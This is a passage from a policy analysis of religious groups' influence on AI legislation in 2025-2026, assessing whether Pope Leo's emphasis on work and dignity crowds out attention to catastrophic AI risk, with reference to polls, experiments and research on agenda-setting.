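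Latter-day Saints lobbied mainly through independent groups. The leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government signed two national letters on AI, but nobody signed either letter on behalf of the church. In Utah, where most legislators are church members, the speaker of the House promised in early 2026 to move ahead with a Companion Chatbot Safety Act, PYMNTS reported. He may well have had religious reasons, but he gave none in his reported remarks, and plenty of secular parents wanted the same law.

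### Federal attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Republican leaders twice tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through a moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill and then through the annual defense bill. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal rule displaces state ones.

The Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025) organized a letter in June against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its signers included an imam, the heads of two evangelical associations and the leaders of the Latter-day Saint women's group. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains that federal and state governments both have a part in protecting citizens, and that AI was already changing schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. About a week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

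It is hard to credit such a lopsided vote to any one group. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also objected to the moratorium. Members of the Faith Family Technology Network were in private contact with the team behind *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast, which Chow describes as a major voice on the right against the moratorium. That contact may have influenced the vote more than the letter did, because Republican senators had more to fear from Bannon's listeners than from a coalition of religious leaders.

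Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the second letter on 24 November with 43 signatures, counting each joint signature as one. Nineteen were from rabbis. Others were from Walter Kim of the NAE; Mat Staver, the founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel; and a member of a Buddhist initiative on AI. The signatories asked Congress to protect children from predatory online environments, people from fake sexual images, and workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making". They also asked it to protect the right of states to try their own policies. They did not mention extinction or loss of control.

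The signers also argued that people closest to a community often understand its needs best. This closely resembles the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, though few of the signers were Catholic and they attributed the idea to democratic government. The idea suits American politics because conservatives who distrust Washington and progressives who distrust technology companies can both accept it.

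Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, as the religious coalition and state lawmakers had both asked on the same day. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation also publicized a poll in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the bill by three to one. Its communications chief told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith" and listen to religious leaders. That is plausible, but his organization recruits religious leaders to influence Congress, and he didn't name a member who had changed a vote.

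The win was temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. After the Democrats won in November, Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that a federal standard had become possible, but did not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

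The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had chosen a friendlier approach in their May 2025 letter to Trump. They called him the "AI President" and said divine providence had put him in a position to guide the technology, according to The Christian Post. Eighteen pastors and other leaders signed, among them the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. They wanted a council to advise on what AI should do as well as what it can do, Fox News reported. They warned against both uncontrollable machines and a world in which work is no longer necessary.

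But the evangelical leaders also told Trump that the United States must win the AI race, though not "at any cost". Perrigo notes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, considered regulation a threat to America's lead in that race. Trump could therefore agree with the letter without changing his policy. He doesn't seem to have created the council.

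### Laws on the most advanced systems

State legislators have also written laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. These laws come closest to what people worried about catastrophe want from a legislature, and religious bodies are very hard to find among the laws' supporters or opponents.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring frontier AI companies to publish plans for safety and for protecting children. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The speaker of the Utah House said he understood the federal government's concerns because the bill touched on national security. He said the House would keep studying it but would "for sure" move forward with a separate bill on companion chatbots. The parents' group ParentsRISE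 asked the governor and legislative leaders to save Fiefia's bill. No church seems to have joined them, and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then won a seat there by defeating a sitting senator, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

Parents were also the most visible group making a moral case for New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In a December 2025 letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), they urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it and complained of heavy lobbying by AI companies. Some had lost children to chatbots or social media. Hochul signed a version of the bill later that month. The law deals mainly with severe accidents and misuse, so these parents were citing harm to their own children as a reason to regulate a much larger danger, an argument religious leaders could also make.

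Religious groups may have helped these laws indirectly. A federal ban on state AI laws would have blocked the RAISE Act as well as any law on chatbots, and the coalitions of 2025 opposed such a ban without exceptions. But the reasons they gave concerned children, workers and victims of fake images, so their opposition is weak evidence that they supported frontier regulation.

Secular safety organizations are trying to recruit religious leaders. The Future of Life Institute sent the evangelical letter to journalists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which promoted the November letter, says it works for AI policy in the public interest, and Chow calls it a safety-focused nonprofit. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* invites pastors and theologians to join a coalition the alliance convened because, it says, "Pulpits reach where policy can't". Because of this help,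 a letter from religious leaders can't always show what they would have put first if nobody had approached them. The help doesn't make the pastors insincere, since churches routinely work with outside experts.

Texts that religious bodies write for governments give some indication of which AI harms they press. In its first formal policy document on AI, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), the G20 Interfaith Forum expresses concern about what unrestricted development could do to future generations. But the document's list of the dangers that religious leaders warn about covers only human relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom, personhood, the environment and warfare, and omits loss of control. Some religious leaders do care about loss of control, as Kim and others showed by signing a red line on superintelligence in 2025, but they have yet to attach it to a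 bill.

### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

The Holy See has more formal power over weapons than over any other AI harm. It is a full member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments have used the treaty's meetings in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and the pope's diplomats have argued against such weapons there since the first expert meeting in 2014. But the members decide by consensus, so any large military power can block what the Holy See wants.

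On 21 November 2026, three weeks after Leo urged progress toward a ban, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules but did not decide whether they would be binding. The United States and Russia had resisted binding rules. The outcome is somewhat closer to Leo's request than either government wanted, but much less than a ban. Many states and a large secular campaign had made similar demands during the preceding 13 years of talks, and there is no good evidence that the pope's appeal changed any government's position.

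In June 2026 the World Council of Churches joined about 200 other organizations in a statement published ahead of informal UN exchanges on military AI. Ecumenical News reports that the signers asked states and technology companies to stop using AI in kill chains, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Their request covered software that suggests targets to an officer, remote biometric surveillance and large language models. They also asked for criminal punishment of anyone who uses AI to commit international crimes.

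The signers' request goes well beyond a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. If software proposes 200 targets a day and an officer approves each in a few seconds, a person has formally made every decision, so a rule requiring a human decision might permit this practice, which the signers oppose. Their request is harder for governments to accept than such a ban, because many armies already depend on software of this kind. The June meeting could not have adopted the request in any case, since it was only an exchange of views.

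Interfaith groups have pressed for nuclear disarmament for decades, and some now give AI as another reason. *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes them renewing those calls around the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments were moving away from disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February, spending on nuclear weapons had risen by nearly 20% in a year, and in May talks on the main nonproliferation treaty had failed to produce an agreed document for the third time in 16 years. A promise to keep AI away from launch decisions would be a smaller request than disarmament, because nuclear powers could accept it without giving up any warheads.

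### Legal personhood

In December 2026 the Faith Family Technology Network published an open letter, "Against Personhood for AI", in response to proposals in Delaware and Argentina to recognize companies run by AI agents. WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reports more than 200 signatures from clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders. InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) reports almost 150 signatories, including technology executives, so the list may have grown between the two reports.

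The archbishops of San Francisco and Denver signed a letter opposing legal personhood for AI, as did the heads of three state Catholic conferences, which lobby legislatures for the bishops. Protestants, Jews and Muslims also signed, along with people who work at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The letter describes AI personhood as a "category error" that would harm society and young people in particular (Christian, 2026, *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI*).

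The signers hold that imitating a person doesn't make something a person, and that AI systems are "made, not born". According to InfoVaticana, they also warn that AI companies could escape responsibility for their products and that romantic relationships with machines could come to seem normal. They add that if the law based personhood on intelligence, people with mental disabilities would appear to be less than persons. The Vatican made this last argument in 2025 when it objected to valuing people by their abilities.

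The liability argument is the strongest for a legislator who doesn't share the religious groups' theology. Suppose an AI agent runs a company that sells faulty car parts, and the company has $5,000 in the bank. If the law treats the company as the only wrongdoer, an injured driver can collect at most $5,000, even if the agent's developer is worth billions. But limited liability already allows much of this for companies that people run, and recognizing a company with an AI manager is not the same as giving the AI rights. Delaware could avoid most of the problem by requiring a human owner or insurance. People who worry about losing control of AI can also object that an AI able to own money and hire staff through a company would be harder to shut down.

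Idaho and Utah had already passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the same states have laws declaring that embryos are people, and asks how legislators can defend both if personhood depends on potential. One possible answer is that AI is "made, not born", but this is incomplete because Catholics also regard an embryo created in a laboratory as a person. The signers would have to add that an embryo is human from the start, however it was created, and that software will never be human.

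Delaware and Argentina had not had time to respond to the letter by 8 December. No one has yet traced a legislative decision to the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the letter cites it, so researchers could do so if either government drops its proposal and a legislator gives the letter as a reason.

### Dealings with AI companies

Some companies have asked for religious advice before any law required it. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah of Anthropic spoke at the launch of the encyclical. He said that how to make an AI system good was not something "a lab can answer" and that religious traditions had considered such questions for millennia. That month, Anthropic announced that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it did not list the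 traditions.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of these meetings with Christians of several denominations. She told the Associated Press that the discussion was more rigorous than her discussions with other technology companies, and compared the staff to people on "a good college campus". Religious leaders and AI companies have also discussed a proposed Faith-AI Covenant at a roundtable. The covenant could achieve more than these discussions, but only if it included promises by the companies that outsiders could check.

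The hope is that religious advice will change companies' products. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written statement of the values they should have, so a rabbi or priest who persuaded the company to change a sentence could in principle affect millions of conversations. Advice might also lead the maker of a companion app to stop it from encouraging lonely users to prefer it to their friends. Companies can also change a design in weeks, while Congress has spent more than a year on the GUARD Act.

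Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that companies can get what they want from religion. He says in Fortune that they tend to treat it as a rule book, a view based on the Abrahamic faiths that fits many others badly. For a Hindu family, worshipping at a festival may matter more than any principle a programmer could copy. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. But no tradition teaches that average, and averaging a Catholic and a secular answer on a question such as assisted suicide might satisfy nobody.

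A more political worry is that these meetings give companies moral cover. A company chooses whom to invite, what to ask and how much to publish, and it can later mention the clergy whether or not it took their advice. Guests who enjoy the access may become slower to criticize. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Olah admitted at the launch that commercial pressure can conflict with doing the right thing, and Wagman (2026) quotes his colleague Dario Amodei calling AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". Such candor makes a company more trustworthy, but it can also make outside rules seem less urgent.

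Similar wording in Church and industry statements is poor evidence that the Church influenced the industry. Technology leaders recently announced ten principles for AI that Christian (2026), in *Experts*, describes as echoing Pope Leo's call to put human dignity first, but companies had been signing similar principles since the Rome Call of 2020. Christian also reports that in September two Catholic experts said the Church was already helping to shape the debate over slowing AI down. Neither the principles nor the experts' statement is evidence that any company changed a product.

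Religious advisers could make the question easier to answer by setting conditions before they attend. They could ask a company to publish their recommendations, state within six months which ones it adopted, and let them criticize it publicly. A company that wanted to use the advice would lose little by agreeing. Anyone could then compare the recommendations with the next version of the model's written values.

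## Whether attention to work and dignity crowds out catastrophic risk

Religious groups took little part in the fights over frontier AI laws, and those laws may have lost useful supporters as a result. The groups' limited involvement doesn't by itself amount to crowding out, which happens only if religious teaching on work and dignity leads lawmakers or the public to give catastrophic risk less attention than they otherwise would.

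Suppose that without Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a Senate committee would have held six hearings on AI catastrophe in a year. If it instead holds four, because senators who admire the pope want two on job losses, the encyclical has crowded out two hearings on catastrophe. If it holds all six and adds two on job losses, catastrophe gets a smaller share of the hearings but no less attention.

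Philosophers have examined the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that this complaint depends on causal claims. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction rose together, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Critics of religious leaders would likewise have to show that catastrophe gets too little attention because of what churches teach about work, rather than because AI companies lobby against regulation or voters find extinction hard to believe.

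### Limited room on the agenda

Crowding out is plausible because legislatures receive far more warnings than they can act on. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that American politicians rarely lack information about problems, since officials, campaigners and lobbyists constantly press it on them, but have difficulty deciding what to take up first. According to Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, committees can work on many issues at once but must take up one at a time to make a decision. Crowding out is therefore more likely in the last weeks of a session, when leaders choose which bills get a vote, than while one committee studies chatbots and another studies safety tests.

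Jones and Baumgartner compared the number of congressional hearings on the economy since the Second World War with economic conditions and with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and how liberal Congress was accounted for about 80% of the variation in hearings. Unemployment had no separate effect once they allowed for public concern. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment often rose or fell without matching changes in public concern or hearings. They suggest that the Cold War, Vietnam and unrest in American cities were competing for attention, and call this the "agenda-crowding effect". This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

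If Congress treats AI the way it treated the economy, a pope who makes voters more anxious about jobs could lead to more hearings on jobs and perhaps fewer on something else. Congress held more hearings on crime, however, as violent crime rose, whether or not more people named crime as the top problem. Visible evidence, such as crime statistics, can apparently put some subjects on the agenda, but no comparable figure exists for AI catastrophe.

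Issues also compete for the public's attention. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, expressed this as an equation. With a single rival issue, it reduces to:

ΔP = bMQ − cNP

P is the share of people who consider an issue the most important, and Q is the share who choose its rival. M and N are the amounts of news coverage of the issue and its rival, and b and c measure how strongly that coverage sways people. The first term is the number of people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the second is the number who switch the other way.

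Suppose 20% of people name job loss as their main worry about AI, 5% name catastrophe, and b and c are equal. The share naming catastrophe stays at 5% if catastrophe gets a quarter as much coverage as job loss, because four times as many people could switch to it as could switch away. If a papal letter then produces a hundred stories about jobs and none about catastrophe, coverage of catastrophe drops below that ratio and the share starts to fall. If the letter also leads reporters to ask about extinction, the share could rise.

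Zhu tested the model on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of polls and news coverage from 1990 and 1991. Some issues took attention from each other, while in other pairs only one issue took attention from the other. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied answers to Gallup's question from 1958 to 2020 and concluded that issues mostly compete.

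Gallup's question partly causes this result, because someone who names one problem as the most important usually can't name another. But Zhu cites studies in which people listed no more than four or five issues on average, even when they could list as many as they liked.

Peng and Zhu also found that issues involving material values, such as prosperity and security, were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterial values, such as having a say in decisions, were more likely to rise together. They did not study AI, but if the pattern holds for it, Leo's passages on jobs and wages are more likely than his passages on who chooses an AI system's values to compete with fear of extinction, which is also about security.

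These theories treat each issue as separate, but layoffs and extinction are both part of the debate about AI. A sermon on layoffs could lead people to pay more attention to AI in general, including its most extreme dangers. Attention to AI has plenty of room to grow. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which the public ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI catastrophe may therefore compete for attention mainly with subjects unrelated to AI.

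### Worry and attention

COVID-19 gave psychologists an unusually good chance to study whether worry about one danger displaces worry about another. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more afraid of one threat makes them less afraid of others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes an opposing theory, "affect generalization", in which worry about one danger spreads to others.

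*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys for both and also tracking Twitter posts and news coverage. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry.

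A British study had a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, while Britain was still under a fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people's views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and on the fourth they fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over the same period, though, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

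Other research is less consistent with this. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* reports that expressions of fear and anxiety declined across nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. Worry may have fallen, or anxious people may have stopped posting about the climate. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

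Evensen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the 2008 recession did reduce concern about climate change, which makes it harder to apply the COVID-19 results to AI. They suggest that climate change had since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry and was therefore harder to displace. Extinction from AI is a newer fear, and job loss is an economic one, so the recession may be the closer comparison.

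Worry and attention affect politics differently. A parishioner who hears a homily about AI and layoffs probably won't become less afraid of extinction. But if she writes to her representative that week, she may write only about layoffs, and the representative won't learn that she also fears extinction. Attention matters more to a legislature, and the evidence that one issue displaces another is also stronger for attention than for worry.

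### Experiments on competing AI risks

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on competing AI risks. The three experiments had 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was and how serious it would be.

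The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The second experiment showed a possible sign of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

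This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about bias and job losses. Leo's critics complain of the reverse, that talk of job losses and dignity makes people forget about extinction, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that welcomes their result, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support that rule, because the effect could be different in the reverse direction. Most people already have firm worries about jobs and misinformation, whereas fear of extinction is less familiar and may be easier to displace. But people who already consider extinction unlikely have little concern to lose.

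One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms, so the data could also be used to test the reverse effect, whether such headlines lower concern about existential risk. The article plots that group's ratings of existential risk in the third experiment but reports no such test. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could run it. The result would be only a partial answer, because the participants read news headlines, not a religious leader's argument about dignity.

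Ratings also can't show which harm people would put first. Someone can rate both job loss and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the question of effects on funding, regulators and institutional agendas.

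Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests whether messages about work or dignity lower concern about catastrophe. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a passage on work from *Magnifica Humanitas*, a warning about extinction, both, or neither. Participants would rate each danger separately to measure worry, then divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among the dangers to measure priority. If the passage on work left the ratings unchanged but reduced the hours given to catastrophe, that would match the pattern from the pandemic.

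Three recent studies bear on this question but don't settle it. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told three groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was distant. If a warning about jobs barely raises worry about jobs, it is unlikely to displace worry about anything else. But Menon and Zhang varied only the date, and a pope's moral argument might affect people more than a forecast does.

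Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. They want stronger rules against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and argue that campaigners should start with everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for wider safeguards. They did not test whether people who sign a petition about jobs later support a law on superintelligence.

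The research firm Engagious came closer to testing that step, though only in focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The pro-safety script began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe. In July it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and participants found catastrophe much more plausible.

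Hearing about current harms did not stop participants from taking catastrophe seriously, but in July it wasn't enough to persuade the conservatives, who needed an actual incident. The groups were small, and Engagious had no comparison group that heard about catastrophe without hearing about jobs first, so nobody can say whether opening with jobs helped. The message "AI is dehumanizing", which the researchers added in August, worked better than July's claim that AI makes people dumber. This is mildly encouraging for religious leaders who want to start from dignity.

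### Leo's demands and the harms they address

Even if attention is limited, an emphasis on work does little damage where the same law would help with both dangers. The table sorts seven of the main demands in *Magnifica Humanitas* by their likely effects if governments carry them out competently. Catastrophic risk here includes AI-assisted war.

| Leo's demand | Effect on harms to work | Effect on catastrophic risk | Overall |
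|---|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight | Helps if inspectors check how employers use AI | Helps if they test models before release | Both |
| Slower adoption | Gives workers and schools time to adjust | Little, since developers can keep building | Mostly work |
| Curbing the arms race | Eases the pressure to automate quickly | Gives developers time to make systems safe | Both, mostly catastrophe |
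| Human control of lethal force | None | Lowers the chance of accidental escalation | Catastrophe |
| Retraining | Helps while there are other jobs | None | Work |
| Shared data | Lets smaller firms share the gains | May help more groups build dangerous systems | Can pull apart |
| Wide access | Spreads the gains to poorer people | Adds to misuse if it covers the strongest models | Can pull apart |

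Three of the encyclical's seven policies would do a fair amount to reduce catastrophic risk, and only retraining is unrelated to it. Judged by its policies alone, the encyclical addresses the critics' concerns more than its silence on AGI suggests.

Whether crowding out occurs depends largely on details that Leo left open, especially about oversight. A new agency with fifty inspectors could assign them all to software that screens job applicants or to the most capable models, and headlines about the law creating the agency would be the same in either case. Crowding out could therefore happen inside the agency years after the law passed, through its budget and hiring. Legislators could prevent this by writing a separate duty into the law for each danger and funding both.

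Sharing AI widely conflicts with preventing catastrophe mainly when the most advanced systems are involved. Giving a clinic in rural Kenya an AI tool for reading X-rays adds nothing to the risk of extinction, but giving everyone an unrestricted copy of the most powerful model could help terrorists as well as clinics. Sharing data raises the same problem, since crop records are harmless but data from experiments on dangerous viruses may not be. Governments could share most tools and data widely and restrict the few that are dangerous, but they would have to settle who decides which to restrict. This would worry anyone who shares Leo's fear of private power, because the companies that build the strongest systems would benefit from keeping them closed.

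### How the emphasis could hinder

Leo's description of AI as an imitation of intelligence could lead people to underrate it, as Häggström fears. In YouGov's poll after the encyclical, many people accepted a similar description without rating AI's reasoning below humans'. But the poll can't show what the others would believe if Leo had described AI differently.

The remedies for job loss may do more harm, because they assume gradual change. Leo also mentions new forms of taxation, as Transformer acknowledges, but he offers no specifics. A labor ministry that followed the encyclical's timetable might spend four years building training colleges. If AI could do most office work within two years, the colleges would open too late, and officials who had planned for slow change would probably also be unprepared for a sudden loss of control over AI.

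Emphasizing retraining may also be a poor way to interest people in politics. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat of losing them with political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Leo also addresses firms and states, but a parishioner who remembers only the advice to learn new skills has no reason to ask her government to act.

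A legislature might also pass one law on AI and consider the subject closed. Utah is weak evidence that attention to work has this effect. The speaker of the House backed a chatbot bill while the frontier AI bill died, but the White House's opposition would probably have killed the frontier bill anyway, and the chatbot bill was about child safety, not work. American religious groups have asked for little legislation on jobs, so their teaching on work has had little chance to displace other bills.

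### How the emphasis could help

Some harms that religious leaders emphasize could make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity, even if nobody builds a system that escapes control. For example, a country with mass unemployment and little agreement about basic facts would find it harder to negotiate a treaty on AI or respond to an engineered pandemic. If so, work on present harms would also reduce catastrophic risk. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how large their effects would be, so it can't show that a dollar spent on unemployment reduces extinction risk as much as a dollar spent on testing models.

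Concentrated power is a clearer point of overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. When asked which three concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose the centralization of power, the two most common answers. Leo writes at length about private power and sets rules for AI in war. His priorities differ from those of people who put extinction first but are close to those of the experts in this study. However, no risk came near a majority, so the study does not prove that Leo chose correctly.

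Religious leaders may also reach people who don't trust the usual messengers. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not move the conservatives in Engagious's first round. A pastor has no AI product to sell, and if he has spent years helping people who lost their jobs, his congregation has some reason to listen when he warns of a less familiar danger. Nobody has tested this with AI, and earlier research on popes and climate change suggests that the effect would depend heavily on whether people already liked the messenger.

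A coalition against present harms can protect laws on catastrophic risk without intending to, as the religious opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws may have done. But its members may leave once they get what they want. A union that wins severance pay and a say over new software has less reason to stay, and it may even welcome the construction jobs at a new data center.

Leo's distrust of competitive races is probably his most useful contribution to preventing a catastrophe. Fear of rivals leads AI companies to cut safety tests and employers to cut staff. A Catholic who has learned to reject "our competitors will do it anyway" as an excuse for layoffs can apply the same reasoning to building superintelligence. However, a country can stop the race among its own employers by regulating them, while restraining the most advanced AI developers requires agreement from other countries.

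Lawmakers may be able to act on catastrophic risk even if the public doesn't fear it. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If voters generally also support such policies regardless of worry, a fall in public worry would matter less than whether anyone puts the policies before a legislature. Attention to work and dignity would then do less harm by reducing public worry than by taking up the time of religious lobbyists, who could have asked for safety tests and mostly haven't.

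### The events of 2026 as a test

Attention to catastrophic risk grew after May 2026, which suggests that *Magnifica Humanitas* did not crowd it out much. By the end of September, 70 British parliamentarians had asked for a bill on superintelligence, Trump and Xi had agreed to explore a system for reporting AI incidents, and a journalist had asked Leo about the danger.

American voters also said they wanted action on loss of control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% said Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Support for the off switch was 83% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats. The poll asked people to agree or disagree with each statement, a format that tends to produce agreement, and they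 gave up nothing by agreeing. It therefore shows that few voters objected to such rules, but not that they would put them ahead of jobs. The poll also had no matching result from before the encyclical.

These events rule out only a very large effect, because attention to catastrophe can rise and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories on AI catastrophe in May and 350 in September, but would have run 400 in September if Leo had written nothing. The encyclical would have crowded out 50 stories that month, even though coverage more than tripled.

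The Hugging Face attack, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay also explain most of the rise far better than anything the Vatican did. Engagious found that a description of the attack changed people's minds within one session, even though most participants hadn't heard of it. Any effect of the encyclical, in either direction, would be very hard to detect beside events of that size.

A better test would compare places or people that the encyclical reached to different degrees. Researchers could count how often members of Congress mentioned AI and jobs, and AI and catastrophe, in speeches before and after 25 May, and compare Catholic members with others from the same party and region. If Catholic members began to talk more about jobs while their mentions of catastrophe grew more slowly than their colleagues' did, that would be evidence of crowding out. If both grew faster among Catholic members,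 the encyclical would more likely have drawn attention to AI as a whole. The speeches are public, so most of the work would be sorting them.
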